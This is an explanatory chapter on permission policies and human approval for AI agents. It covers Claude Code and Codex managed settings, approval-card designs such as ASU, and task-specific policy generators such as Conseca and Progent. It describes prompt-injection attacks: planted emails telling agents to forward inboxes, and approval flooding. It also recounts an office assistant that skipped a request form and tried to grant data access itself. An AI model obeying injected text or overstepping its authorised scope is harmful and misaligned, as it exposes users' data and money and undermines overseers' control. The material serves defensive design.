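Claude Code lets an organisation set managed settings that override everyone else's. According to Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings*, an administrator can enter them in a web console, distribute them through the software that manages the company's computers, or place a file in a system folder on each machine. The console restricts who may edit them, and according to Anthropic's *Server-managed settings*, a user without access has to ask one of the organisation's owners to make the change.

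Four layers of settings rank below the managed layer. From highest to lowest, they are options for a single session, a user's private settings for one project, the project's shared settings and the user's settings for all projects. When two layers set the same single value, such as the default model, Claude Code generally uses the value from the higher layer. It combines lists from different layers, including lists of permission rules. Because it checks deny rules first, a developer cannot cancel the organisation's prohibition by adding a permission. But the developer can loosen the policy by permitting anything that the organisation has neither prohibited nor marked "ask".

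An administrator can close such gaps with a setting that makes Claude Code apply only the managed permission rules, but this also discards prohibitions that developers have written for themselves. An equivalent setting for the accounts agent would override the bookkeeper's wish to check the printing firm's bills. For a few other settings, Claude Code follows the strictest-answer principle more closely and accepts a lower layer's value when it is stricter than the managed one.

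Administrators can also unintentionally override each other's policies. By default, Claude Code takes its managed settings from the highest-ranked source that contains any policy and ignores nearly everything in the others. The web console ranks above files on the machine, so an administrator who sets one unrelated option in the console could switch off most of a policy that a colleague had placed in a file. Since version 2.1.242, administrators can have Claude Code merge the sources instead. Merging combines the sources' permissions as well as their prohibitions, so Anthropic advises it only if administrators control every source. A status command shows the source in use and, in recent versions, the ones that Claude Code skipped.

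Mistyped settings are another risk. If a managed permission rule is invalid, Claude Code skips it with a warning and enforces the rest, so a misspelled prohibition has no effect until someone notices the warning and fixes the rule. Claude Code handles some other errors more cautiously, such as approving no external tool servers if the list of approved ones is invalid as a whole. But it ignores an invalid version limit, so that a bad update cannot stop everyone from starting the program.

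Managed settings also have gaps. A developer with administrator rights on a laptop can edit the settings file, although the company's device software can restore it on a schedule. Sessions that run on Anthropic's servers do not read the laptop's file, so their rules have to come from the console. The policy does not apply to someone who uses a different program to call the same model.

### Administrator requirements in Codex

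OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes requirements, which Codex users cannot override, from managed defaults, which are starting values that users can change during a session. Codex restores the defaults at the next start. Requirements can restrict which approval settings a user may choose, which files the agent may read and who reviews its requests. An administrator could, for example, remove the option of never asking for approval.

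In Codex, an administrator's rules about commands can only have the outcome "prompt" or "forbidden", so an administrator cannot use them to grant a dangerous permission to the whole company by mistake. Codex combines these rules with users' own rules and applies the strictest one that matches. As in Claude Code, users can still allow commands that the administrator's rules don't mention.

Requirements can differ between groups of users, but if someone belongs to two groups, Codex applies only the first group's requirements and does not use the second's to fill the gaps. Suppose the first group, contractors, has requirements that make files read-only, and the second, engineers, has requirements that make approval prompts mandatory. For an engineer who is also a contractor, files are read-only, but Codex does not enforce the rule about prompts. An administrator who wants a rule to apply to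 both groups has to include it in each group's requirements.

According to OpenAI, Codex runs without the requirements from its cloud service if it finds no valid saved copy and then fails to fetch a new one. An administrator should test this on the installed version, because the behaviour can change between releases. Codex also separately reads a system file on each computer, where a company can keep its most important requirements.

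OpenAI (2026) describes its use of these controls in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*. Requirements give its staff a common baseline, and the company tests different configurations by team, user group and environment. It also uses the agents' logs to see how often network restrictions block or interrupt work, and adjusts the rollout accordingly. OpenAI doesn't report how many rules it changed or whether the changes prevented any harm, so the article is better evidence that a large company can work this way than that the method succeeds.

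### Whose rules the program enforces

How firm a rule is depends partly on who wrote it. Wang, Li and Tian surveyed 14 policy layers in production systems. The layers come from 11 products, by a count of their list. Three of the layers belong to Claude Code: its written guidance for the model, its list of blocked commands, and its hooks, which are small programs that can check a tool call before it runs.

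Wang and colleagues classify 11 of the 14 layers as static, meaning that someone fixes the rules before deployment. People set the rules for the other three at the start of a session. Wang and colleagues found no production layer whose rules a system generates or rewrites during execution, although four of the research proposals they studied work that way. Static rules are predictable, but they become outdated as companies give their agents new tools. In Claude Code, a user who clicks "don't ask again" adds a permission in the middle of a session, and the program reloads its settings files when they change. Wang and colleagues discuss such clicks under approvals, so a policy they count as static may still gain permissions during a session.

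The researchers count 5 of the 14 layers as depending on the model obeying written instructions. That number is approximate because two of their examples, including the planning instructions of the coding agent Devin, are missing from their list of 14.

They also found that the author's role predicts how a rule is enforced. Ordinary users mostly write instructions in plain language, which only the model applies. Developers write configuration files or code, which a separate program applies, and administrators have access to controls in the operating system or the cloud service. The researchers conclude that users get the least reliable enforcement by default and can't get anything better without becoming developers. But in their own data, a program enforces the rules in two of the four production layers they attribute to end users, Claude Code's list of blocked commands and the permission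 options in GitHub's Copilot CLI. A better interface could presumably give more users the same protection, for example by letting the bookkeeper enter a number in a box labelled "ask me above" instead of writing code.

### Changing a rule step by step

Suppose the paper supplier's bills have risen to about 800 dollars a month, and the bookkeeper is tired of approving them. She proposes that the agent ask for approval only when an invoice from this supplier is above 900 dollars. The other rules, including the 1,500-dollar limit on a vendor's 30-day total, would stay the same.

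She first writes down the exact change and the reason for it. The company keeps its policy under version control, which stores every past version and records who changed it and when. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* notes that Claude Code's permission files can go into version control, and OpenAI tells administrators to put Codex's managed settings under change control. A history helps people find and reverse a bad change, but it doesn't prevent one. The checking program should therefore load only a version that an authorised person has released, from a place where the agent cannot write.

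The finance director then reviews the proposal. She needs to see both the new wording and the decisions it would change, because a small edit to a rule can affect many payments. A set of test calls with expected answers makes the changed decisions easier to spot.

| Test call | Current rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the paper supplier 320 dollars | Allow | Allow |
| Pay the paper supplier 800 dollars | Ask | Allow |
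| Pay the paper supplier 800 dollars after paying it 900 in the past 30 days | Ask | Ask |
| Pay the paper supplier 800 dollars into a new account | Deny | Deny |
| Pay a different listed vendor 800 dollars | Ask | Ask |
| Change the paper supplier's bank details | Deny | Deny |

Only the second answer should change. If the new version also allowed the payment to a different vendor, the bookkeeper would have written the exception too broadly. Codex has a small version of this safeguard. Its rules can include examples of commands that must and must not match, and Codex checks them when it loads the file. Tests cover only the cases someone thought of, so for important rules the company could also compare the old and new versions mathematically, using a tool such as Cedar Analysis.

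The company can next run the proposed rule in a trial that only logs its decisions. For two months, the program would keep asking the bookkeeper about 800-dollar bills while recording what the new rule would have done. If she refused a bill that the new rule would have paid, the director should find out why before adopting the rule. Two or three uneventful bills are weak evidence that the rule is safe, because a fraudster may not have tried anything during the trial. A log-only trial is also the wrong choice when a rule urgently needs to be narrowed. If the company has just discovered that criminals are exploiting a rule, they can keep doing so until it enforces the stricter replacement.

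Once the director approves the change, she gives the exception an end date, perhaps the end of the year. When it expires, the agent goes back to asking about bills above 500 dollars, and the bookkeeper has to request the exception again if she still wants it. Expiry works well for permissions but can be dangerous for prohibitions. If the rule against changing bank details expired, the agent could become free to change them without anyone having decided to allow it. The company can set a reminder to review a prohibition and leave it in force until someone deliberately removes it.

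Sometimes a permission has to end before its expiry date. If the paper supplier reports that criminals have taken over its email account, the bookkeeper should be able to suspend payments at once. How soon the suspension takes effect depends on when running agents receive the new rules. Claude Code checks for changes from Anthropic's console every hour and from device-management software every 30 minutes. Codex's command-line program reads settings updated through Apple's device-management system the next time it starts. An agent could send money to a thief during these delays, so the company also needs a way to cut off the agent's access to the bank directly in an emergency. The payment program should also recheck the rules immediately before each transfer, including transfers that someone has already approved.

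A policy may also block a legitimate payment that is urgent. For example, the only courier available today may be new, and the office manager who confirms vendors may be ill. The company should decide in advance who may make an exception. It is usually safest for that person to pay the bill through the company's bank, without changing the agent's rules. If the agent has to make the payment, the permission should cover only that payment and expire within minutes. Granting it should alert the finance director, who reviews it the next day. The agent should not be able to declare an emergency itself, because fraudulent invoices often include claims of urgency that it might accept as true.

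After an incident, the company needs to know which rule allowed the action, who approved that rule, and what else the agent did under it. OpenAI logs users' requests, approval decisions, tool results and network blocks for such investigations, and an AI system analyses them for the security team. The accounts department could then add the harmful payment to its test calls, so that somebody notices if a later edit would allow it again. It should also look for similar payments, since the one it found may not have been the first.

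### Why permissions tend to grow

Even a careful company is likely to add permissions faster than it removes them, because people complain when a missing permission blocks their work, but an unnecessary one causes no trouble until someone misuses it. Adding a permission may take a single click on "always allow". To remove it, someone has to remember it exists, find it and work out whether anyone still depends on it. Removal can be even harder when permissions are spread across several files. Claude Code, for example, combines permissions from several settings files, so deleting an entry from one doesn't remove a matching entry from another.

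Wang and colleagues found that most production systems let users widen an agent's boundaries during a session but not narrow them. They name two systems that support narrowing, the administrator policy in the Cursor code editor and the open-source agent OpenClaw. They also note that editing Claude Code's settings can in principle narrow its boundaries, so the count depends on how much support a system must provide to qualify. Claude Code has a screen that lists each permission rule and the file it came from, which at least lets users find rules to remove.

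The researchers also state that users rarely narrow boundaries they have widened, but they offer no measurements. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides some indirect support, reporting that a growing share of users have written their own rules allowing shell commands. This does not prove that each user's list keeps growing, although it would be surprising if many users were removing rules.

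Wang and colleagues propose that agents let users revoke permissions and tighten boundaries during a session, and warn them when their "always allow" choices have added up to much wider permissions. A company could go further by recording when the agent last used each permission and removing any unused for 90 days, unless someone gave a reason to keep it. The accounts agent would then lose its permission to pay the annual insurance bill, so the bookkeeper would have to approve that payment each year.

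## A person approves each consequential action

Once the accounts agent is no longer allowed to pay the annual insurance bill, the bookkeeper has to check it herself. She may notice that the premium has doubled and call the broker to ask why. Some researchers think a person should judge many more of an agent's actions this way.

### The case for asking the user

Wang and colleagues make the fullest case for keeping people in these decisions. They first argue that a model checking each action against the user's request has to treat that request as an accurate statement of what the user wants, and requests are often vague. "Fix this bug" does not specify which files the agent may change. A request can also authorise too much. A user who tells an agent to read a file and follow its instructions has agreed in advance to whatever the file contains, including anything an attacker added.

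More careful wording would help with some of this, but sometimes the model has no access to the missing information. Suppose the bookkeeper asks the agent to pay the printing firm's invoices, but the finance director told her over lunch to hold back one of them because of a dispute. Even a more capable model couldn't know about that instruction. Wang and colleagues cite experiments on software tasks with missing details, in which agents that could ask questions succeeded up to 74% more often than agents that could not. The questions were about how to do the task, so the result supports asking users for information more than it supports asking them for permission.

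In the interviews and survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners thinking about permission cared about whether an action matched what they wanted, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. A written rule can take account of whether an action can be undone, but only the user can settle whether it matches what they wanted.

Wang and colleagues also consider it circular to use one model to guard another, because text that manipulates the agent may manipulate the guard too. A company could limit what the guard sees and decides, but they cite research in which models trained as judges became much less accurate on material unlike their training data. They expect better models to make fewer mistakes, but they expect the circularity and the gaps in what users tell the models to remain.

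People can also be deceived, for example by false invoices. Requiring a person's approval still helps because an attacker then has to deceive both the agent and someone who has different weaknesses and can check information in other ways, such as by telephone.

The last argument is that companies already work this way. Wang and colleagues found that 15 of 21 production systems ask for approval at run time, and they treat this as a natural experiment. It is weaker evidence than a natural experiment, since a company might add approval prompts simply because they are easy to build or shift the blame to the user. The survey also relied on public documentation, which may leave out some of the systems' safeguards.

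Much of the case for approvals also supports written rules. Wang and colleagues count writing a policy as human participation, and their example of a user expressing intent directly is a rule that lets an agent read one folder. The argument about missing information favours approvals more specifically, since the bookkeeper may learn about a dispute after writing her rules. In an experiment with 113 people without software backgrounds, participants who approved each action blocked about 20 percentage points more of the agent's unrequested actions than participants who set rules in advance (Yan, 2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*).

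### What current agents show the approver

Approval prompts are more common in products than in research. Michael and Roesner found that only three of the 21 proposals they reviewed let the user's answer decide whether an action went ahead, while four of the five commercial agents did so at least some of the time.

Products differ in how much they tell the user when asking for approval. According to Wang and colleagues, some prompts, including the defaults in ChatGPT's Actions feature and the general-purpose agent Manus, give almost no context. Claude Code shows the command it wants to run, which is enough for many programmers but would not mean much to a bookkeeper. A single line showing a command is still the most common prompt in production. More helpful displays include Claude Code's preview of the exact changes to a file and the plan that the coding agent Devin presents before starting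 work. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the approver correct the arguments of a tool call instead of just accepting or rejecting it.

Wang and colleagues estimate that asking a coding agent to reorganise a program's login code can produce dozens of approval prompts. One way to reduce the number is to let the agent work freely inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer, and have it ask only before acting outside it. Anthropic reported that this cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%.

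*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform that makes a similar distinction. In its "approve" mode, an agent can edit the user's project files without asking but needs permission to write elsewhere in the user's home folder, partly because such a write could change the agent's own permissions. The agent must also ask before submitting a scientific workflow, even if the user has turned off confirmations for routine commands. The user can instead choose an "autopilot" mode with no confirmations.

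### What makes an approval meaningful

In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill argue that an approval protects people only if a compromised agent cannot produce it and it commits to exactly the action that executes.

Both conditions come from online banking. A bank may ask for a password and a one-time code, but a customer who types both into a fake website gives both to the same thief. The code helps only if someone who steals the password can't also get the code. European payment rules also require each code to be valid only for a specific amount and payee. A thief who intercepts a code for a 40-euro payment to a florist therefore can't use it to send himself 4,000 euros.

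A "yes" in the agent's chat fails the first condition because the agent writes the question and anyone who can post in the conversation can answer it. Kodathala and colleagues recount a case from *Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 study of agents under attack, in which an agent asked for confirmation before a destructive reset. Someone other than the agent's owner had requested the reset, and that same person gave both of the confirmations the agent received.

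A company could instead send the approval request to the bookkeeper's phone, where the agent cannot approve it itself. But if the agent writes the request, she may still approve a $4,800 payment mislabeled as the paper supplier's usual invoice.

| Type of approval | Can the agent produce it? | What the approver reads | What the approval permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" in the agent's chat | Yes | The agent's question | Whatever the agent does next |
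| Approval of a whole session, by phone | No | A request to continue | Any action in that session |
| Card with the agent's text, by phone | No | The agent's description | One tool call, which may not match the description |
| Effect-bound approval with a trusted card | No | The details of the tool call | That tool call only |

An agent can go beyond what it was approved to do without anyone attacking it. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product developer Vivek Vuppala describes testing an office assistant that could file requests for access to company data. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. The assistant skipped the request form and tried to grant the access itself.

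Vuppala proposes that each approval cover only one request for one person to view one dashboard. A different dashboard or a higher level of access would need a new confirmation. He would accept the user's existing login for routine requests, but riskier ones would require something the agent cannot produce, such as a tap on a passkey. A passkey is a secret key on the user's device that signs a message after the user unlocks it, for example with a fingerprint.

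### From tool call to signed approval

Kodathala and colleagues built a system called ASU (Agent Step-Up) that meets both conditions. Its central part is a gateway, an enforcement point that runs on a separate computer from the agent and holds the credentials needed to carry out actions. If the accounts agent tried to pay the paper supplier 4,800 dollars, ASU would work as follows.

1. The agent sends the tool call to the gateway. It can attach an explanation in its own words.
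2. The gateway puts the call into a standard form that lists the tool, the type of effect, every argument and every recipient. It leaves out the agent's explanation and refuses any argument that the tool does not define.
3. The gateway calculates a digest of the standard form. A digest is a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint, so changing one digit of the account number would produce a different digest.
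4. The gateway checks the company's policy. If the outcome is "ask", it stores the call and gives the agent only a reference number.
5. The bookkeeper opens the approval page on her phone, and the gateway draws a card from the stored call.
6. If she approves, her passkey signs a message that contains the digest and the reference number.
7. The agent returns with the reference number. The gateway checks the signature and runs the stored call once. If the agent has sent different arguments this time, the gateway refuses.

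The standard form matters because an agent can write the same call in several ways. For example, the call may name a shortcut that points to a file, and the person approving the change should know which file will change. ASU replaces shortcuts with the real location where it can.

A card for the payment might look like this:

```
PAY 4,800.00 USD to "Northside Paper"

  Account        "4417 2090"
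  Invoice        "2231"
  Requested by   accounts agent, for the bookkeeper
  Expires        in 15 minutes

  Agent's explanation (untrusted)     [tap to read]

  [ Deny ]       [ Approve with passkey ]
```

Several rules make ASU's cards hard to distort. The title lists every recipient, so an extra one is not hidden among the details. The card marks invisible characters and shortens very long values, with a button to show the rest. Names that the agent chose appear in a separate section so that the approver does not confuse them with the gateway's labels.

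The bookkeeper can also tick "allow similar", which is narrower than a typical "always allow". It fixes every argument except some free text and the amount, which has a limit, so the agent can never use it to pay someone else. The permission applies to one tool in one session, and it ends after a set time, number of uses or total amount.

Kodathala and colleagues used Tamarin, a program that analyses security protocols mathematically, to prove that ASU executes only what the person approved. The proof rests on three assumptions. The first is that the person decides from the trusted part of the card and ignores the agent's explanation. The second is that only the phone's owner can register its first passkey. The third is that the approval page shows the same action that it sends to the passkey for signing, which is necessary because the passkey has no display. When the researchers dropped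 any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found a successful attack.

### Approvals in existing software

Microsoft's toolkit for governing agents and Google's Agent Payments Protocol already tie an approval to an exact action, and the researchers do not claim to have invented the idea. They tried to change the action after approval in both systems and failed. The displays shown to approvers were less reliable. Google's sample card, for example, identifies a payee by a name the merchant chose, so two payees can look the same. Showing the payee's unique identifier as well would distinguish them.

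Kodathala and colleagues also examined ten toolkits for building agents. For eight approval mechanisms, they could measure whether the action that ran was the one approved. Three passed, one passed in part, and four allowed someone to change the action after approval. Storing the approved call and running only that copy, as ASU does, would close this gap. In the researchers' reading, none of the toolkits produces an approval record that an outsider, such as an auditor, could verify.

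These findings describe what the toolkits provide by default, and a careful developer can add the missing protections. The researchers did not test Claude Code, Codex or Cursor, so the results do not show how well approvals work in the best-known coding agents.

### Tests with simulated approvers

The evaluation of ASU used no human subjects. The approvers were either language models or simple simulations of a person, with error rates the researchers assumed. The results can show what an approver could notice under different kinds of approval, but not how often a real bookkeeper would notice it.

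Kodathala and colleagues tested four ways of misusing an approval after someone had given it, such as changing the action or using the approval twice. All four succeeded every time when the approval covered a whole session. None succeeded against ASU, which ties the approval to the action, in tests with a simulated approver who sometimes overlooked details. ASU's result follows from its design, because the gateway can run only calls it has stored.

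The trusted card deals with an agent that lies before the approval. The researchers tested it on 609 combinations of an ordinary task and a harmful one from the AgentDojo benchmark. In each, the agent described the harmful action as the one the user wanted. The harmful action went through 54% of the time when the agent wrote the card, compared with 3% when ASU's card was used. All of the cases in that 3% involved actions that the policy allowed without asking.

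That 3% applies to a simulated approver who compares the whole card with the task and never misses anything. The researchers also simulated one who believes the agent's explanation whenever it is on the screen. With this approver, harmful actions succeeded 54% of the time with ASU's card, the same as with the agent's. Removing the explanation from the card reduced this to 5%. A company whose staff are in a hurry might do better to leave the explanation out, even if that makes some requests harder to understand.

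Shortening the card can also let more harmful actions through. In a simulation where the agent described its actions honestly and the approver sometimes missed details, harmful actions succeeded 20% of the time with a card that showed only the payee and the amount, compared with 6% with the full card. Those two fields don't suit an email, which has no amount and whose most important detail may be in its text.

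The researchers then used 15 language models from nine vendors as approvers. Each model saw the user's request with either the agent's description or the trusted card. Across 23 harmful requests, the models refused 30% with only the description and 98% with the card, and every model did better with the card. Unlike the trusting simulated approver, the models did about equally well whether or not the card included the agent's explanation.

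The models also refused 16% of harmless requests when they saw the card, and none when they saw the description. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test. The researchers had used placeholder text for the contents of messages and files, and the models refused to approve sending a placeholder instead of a real report. Without those refusals, the rate was about 2%. A more detailed card gives an approver more to object to, so designers need to present messages in the form their users expect.

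The phone made no measurable difference. Trusted code that drew the same card on the agent's own computer did as well in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the other three differed only because the computer version lacked the "allow similar" option. However, the attacker never controlled the computer's display in these tests, and that is when a separate phone should matter most. The phone's signature also lets an outsider verify later what the passkey approved. A company that needs neither protection could get most of the measured benefit from a trusted window on the bookkeeper's screen.

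### The Verifiable Action Card

An agent that works through a browser may request only a click, so an accurate card requires finding out what the button does. The button's label is unreliable because whoever made the web page chose it. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) proposes that trusted code in the browser inspect each form before the agent submits it. The code reads where the form will send its data, who the recipient is and how much money is involved, including in fields that are not visible on the page.

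The browser shows these details in its own window, outside the web page, with "Deny" as the default. It adds a warning if the recipient or amount does not appear in the user's instructions, or if the user only asked for information and the agent is about to submit something. After the user approves, the browser blocks the outgoing request if its recipient or amount differs from what the user approved.

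Irshad and colleagues tested the Verifiable Action Card on 24 scenarios, 13 attacks and 11 ordinary tasks. Across five models, attacks succeeded 78% of the time without confirmation. An ordinary confirmation based on the button's label reduced this only to 72%, while the card reduced it to zero. With the card, the agents completed 78% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 80% without confirmation, and asked the user for confirmation about once per task.

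The approver was again a simulation that refused every action with a warning, so the zero is evidence that the browser's checks worked on these attacks, but the test didn't measure whether people would heed the warnings. Three of the five models also had 20 or fewer trials in the comparison between no confirmation and the card. The comparison with ordinary confirmations is still informative, because attacks got past those when the approver saw a misleading label, and the new card replaced that label with a description of what the form would actually do.

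### When there are too many requests

Even when the card is truthful, an agent can ask repeatedly until someone approves. ASU allows one unanswered card per session, merges identical requests, limits how fast the agent can ask, and locks it out after three refusals. These limits reduced the success rate of flooding the simulated approver with requests from 100% to between 45% and 60%. The attack still succeeded that often because each remaining request was another chance for the approver to make a mistake. The researchers could measure this in seven toolkits, none of which had any such limit.

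Wang and colleagues accept that constant prompts turn users into "OK-button machines". They point to browser security warnings, which most people ignored until designers simplified the wording, showed fewer warnings and made the safe choice automatic. They favour having agents ask only about risky actions. RTBAS, a research system that did this, blocked every targeted attack in controlled tests, with a 2% loss in usefulness. However, none of the 21 production systems had adopted the method.

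Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who, through fatigue, becomes more likely to approve with each prompt. In their central scenario, attacks succeeded in 62% of sessions when the agent never asked for approval, 35% when it asked about everything, and 31% when it asked only about large amounts and new payees. The ranking changed when they assumed a different rate of fatigue, so the small gap between the last two figures is not a good reason to choose one policy over the other.

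In the last case, most of the successful attacks used actions that no longer needed a person's approval under the policy. Similarly, a false 320-dollar invoice goes through without approval because it is below the accounts agent's 500-dollar threshold.

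## A model writes the rules for each task

The accounts agent's 500-dollar threshold is the same whatever the bookkeeper asks the agent to do. The agent needs permission to make payments when she asks it to pay this week's invoices, but not when she only wants a summary of them. Even during the summary task, the policy would let it pay a false 320-dollar bill. A policy written for that task alone could leave out permission to make payments. Few people would want to write a new policy before every request, so several research groups have tried having a language model do it.

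### Why one policy does not suit every task

Whether an action is safe often depends on its purpose. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) gives the example of deleting an email. Deleting it may be right when the user is clearing out junk, but that also depends on what the email says and whether the account is for work or personal use. A fixed policy can't account for all of this, so it is too loose for some tasks or too tight for others, as with the agent that commented on GitLab issues.

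This problem grows as an agent does more kinds of tasks. Tsai and Bagdasarian write that, ideally, a personal security expert would write rules for each request. They propose a language model as the next best option because it can adapt to the details of a request and is cheap enough to use every time.

The user could set the permissions for each task instead, but Christodorescu and colleagues point out that the user may know nothing about security. Companies that provide agents still advise users to turn on tools only when they need them, which leaves users to do a security expert's job by hand.

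Tsai and Bagdasarian accept that ordinary access controls may suit agents with narrow jobs, and that companies would probably keep hand-written rules or human confirmation for risky actions such as unlocking a door. A model can draft permanent rules for people to review before deployment, but the rules it writes for a single task usually take effect within seconds, without review.

### How Conseca works

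Tsai and Bagdasarian's system, Conseca, keeps the model that writes the rules away from anything an attacker might have written. It works as follows.

1. The user gives the agent a task.
2. A separate language model, the policy generator, receives the user's request, the documentation for the agent's tools, some example policies and trusted input. Trusted input is information that, in the developer's judgement, an outside attacker cannot alter, such as the date or the user's name.
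3. The generator writes a policy. For each tool, it states whether the agent may use the tool, what conditions the arguments must meet, and the reason in plain English.
4. The agent starts work and reads whatever it needs, including emails from outsiders. An ordinary program compares each tool call with the policy before the call runs.
5. If the policy allows the call, it runs. Otherwise the program refuses it and returns the reason, and the agent can try something else.

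The generator finishes writing the rules before the agent opens any email, so a malicious email cannot influence them. The email may still fool the agent, but the checking program will refuse any call outside the policy.

Developers have to choose the trusted input carefully. Given a list of email addresses, the generator can let the agent email only one team instead of everyone at the company. But an email address can be long enough to contain instructions, so Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest trusting addresses only from a domain that someone monitors. Their prototype also trusted file and folder names, which could be risky if the agent saves attachments under names that the senders chose.

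### A policy for urgent emails

In one example, a user named Alice asks the agent to find her unread work emails and reply to any that are urgent. The generator's policy includes these two rules:

- The agent may send an email if the sender is Alice, the recipient has an address at work.com and the subject contains the word "urgent". The stated reason is that the agent has to send urgent replies.
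- The agent may not delete any email, because the task does not involve deletion.

These rules would stop a misled agent from sending Alice's mail to an address outside the company. But they don't fit the task very well. A reply to an email titled "Server down" would normally keep that title, which doesn't contain "urgent", so the program would block it. And according to the generator's explanation, the recipient must be one of the work users on the email list, but the rule accepts any work.com address.

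Conseca's explanations should help people notice such mismatches. Developers can ask users to approve each policy before the agent starts and log policies for later audits. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts, "perhaps automated", to check that the explanations match the rules. A company is unlikely to have an expert read every policy if its agent gets a new one with each request.

### The 20-task test

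Tsai and Bagdasarian built a small prototype on a Linux computer, using Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 Google model. They gave the agent 20 tasks involving files and email, such as removing duplicate files and reporting the result, and ran each task five times. They compared Conseca with an agent that had no policy and with two fixed policies. The permissive policy allowed everything except deletion, and the restrictive one blocked every action that changed anything.

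| Policy | Average tasks completed, out of 20 | Blocked inappropriate forwarding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed, permissive | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed, restrictive | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

The agent could not complete any task under the restrictive policy, because every task required it to write something. The permissive policy is a more useful comparison. Conseca completed almost as many tasks and blocked a harmful action that the permissive policy allowed.

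Most of the failures came from the agent itself. It failed six tasks even without a policy, including one very similar to Alice's request, where dealing with the urgent emails took more than the 100 commands the researchers allowed. Under both Conseca and the permissive policy, it failed two further tasks, taking notes for an agenda and summarising important emails. Both policies blocked steps that the tasks didn't strictly require, such as creating an empty file before writing to it, and the agent didn't find another way. A current model would probably cope better with being blocked like this.

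There is less evidence about security. The researchers planted one email with instructions to forward messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to an employee. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to categorize emails. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. This test shows that the idea can work, but one email is too few to estimate how often it would stop attackers.

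### What Conseca cannot foresee

The task in which Conseca allowed the forwarding shows its main limit. When a user asks an agent to do what an email says, the generator has to write the policy without reading the email. It can allow nearly anything the sender might ask for, which also helps an attacker, or it can guess what the email asks for and risk blocking the actual request. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge this problem and suggest asking the user for more information, or cleaning up tool results so that the generator can safely use some of them.

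The prototype also checks each action without considering earlier ones, so it can't limit totals such as the number of emails the agent sends. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) argues that a compromised agent could exploit this by working out what the policy allows, then combining permitted actions into a harmful sequence. Conseca may make this easier, because the reason it returns with each refusal shows the agent where the limits are.

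Villa and colleagues also object that Conseca protects one language model with another and assumes that the second is safe. The objection is fair if the trusted input contains text from outsiders. A generator can also write a bad rule when nobody is attacking it. But an attacker who can only send emails has much less influence over Conseca's generator than over the agent, because the generator never reads those emails.

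### How Progent changes rules during a task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach to tasks that depend on what an email says. In the current version of the system, from May 2026, a model can revise the policy while the agent works, but the model needs approval to add permissions.

Progent starts much as Conseca does. A model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, and a program blocks every call that the policy doesn't allow. After each tool call, a model assesses whether the result might require a rule change, without seeing the result. Sending an email, for example, rarely gives the agent new information. If a change might be necessary, a model reads the result and proposes a new policy.

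At this point an attacker's text can reach the model, so Progent does not automatically accept the proposal. It uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver looks for a tool call that the new policy would allow and the old one would not. If no such call exists, the change is a narrowing and takes effect at once. Otherwise, it is an expansion and needs approval.

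A change can be an expansion even when it tightens a limit. Suppose the accounts agent may pay vendor 218 up to $500, and a new policy lowers this limit to $300 but also allows payments to vendor 219. The new policy is an expansion because the agent could now pay $200 to vendor 219, which the old policy did not allow.

A company can set Progent to send expansions to a person, accept them all, refuse them all, or accept them automatically only for certain tools, such as those that read trusted local data.

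### The to-do list example

Shi and colleagues illustrate Progent with a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice titled "TODOs for the week". The agent cannot know the tasks until it has found the email. The policy goes through five versions, one for each of the agent's tool calls.

| Version | What the agent has just learned | Change to the policy | How it takes effect |
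|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | The user's request | Allows a search for an email with that sender and title | First policy |
| P2 | The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack | Also allows reading emails, looking up Slack details and sending Slack messages | Expansion, needs approval |
| P3 | The user's Slack name is "alice" | Limits Slack messages to "alice" | Narrowing, automatic |
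| P4 | One of the recent emails contains an attack | None | Same rules as P3 |
| P5 | The program has blocked a call | None | Same rules as P4 |

The agent reads the recent emails to summarise them, and one contains a planted instruction to send the whole inbox to a stranger. If the model that updates the policy recognises the attack, it proposes no change. If it misses the attack, it may propose permission to send email. The solver classifies that proposal as an expansion, and the approver can refuse it, which leaves P4 the same as P3.

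The agent follows the injected instructions and tries to email the contents of the inbox to the stranger. P4 has no rule that allows sending email, so the program blocks the call and returns the reason to the agent. The agent then posts the summary to the user's Slack, which P5 allows, and finishes the task.

The solver would classify Alice's request and the attacker's the same way, because both add permissions. The approver has to recognise that the user asked for Alice's tasks and not the stranger's. Approving P2 also lets the agent send Slack messages to anyone until it learns the user's Slack name. A cautious approver could ask for the recipient first.

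### Why permissions cannot grow without approval

Shi and colleagues prove that Progent never adds a permission without approval, a property they call monotonic confinement. The proof uses the set of all tool calls that a policy P allows, written A(P). When a model proposes a new policy P′, Progent accepts it automatically only if every call in A(P′) is already in A(P). As long as nobody approves an expansion, the successive policies therefore form a chain:

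A(P₁) ⊇ A(P₂) ⊇ A(P₃) ⊇ …

Each set contains the next one, so a call missing from the first set cannot appear in a later one. After someone approves an expansion, a new chain starts from the approved policy. In the to-do example, that chain starts at P2, which doesn't allow sending email, so P3, P4 and P5 can't allow it either.

Progent checks a proposal by turning each tool's old and new rules into logical formulas, much as Cedar Analysis does. A call satisfies a formula when it matches at least one "allow" rule and no "forbid" rule. A solver then checks whether every call that satisfies the new formula also satisfies the old one.

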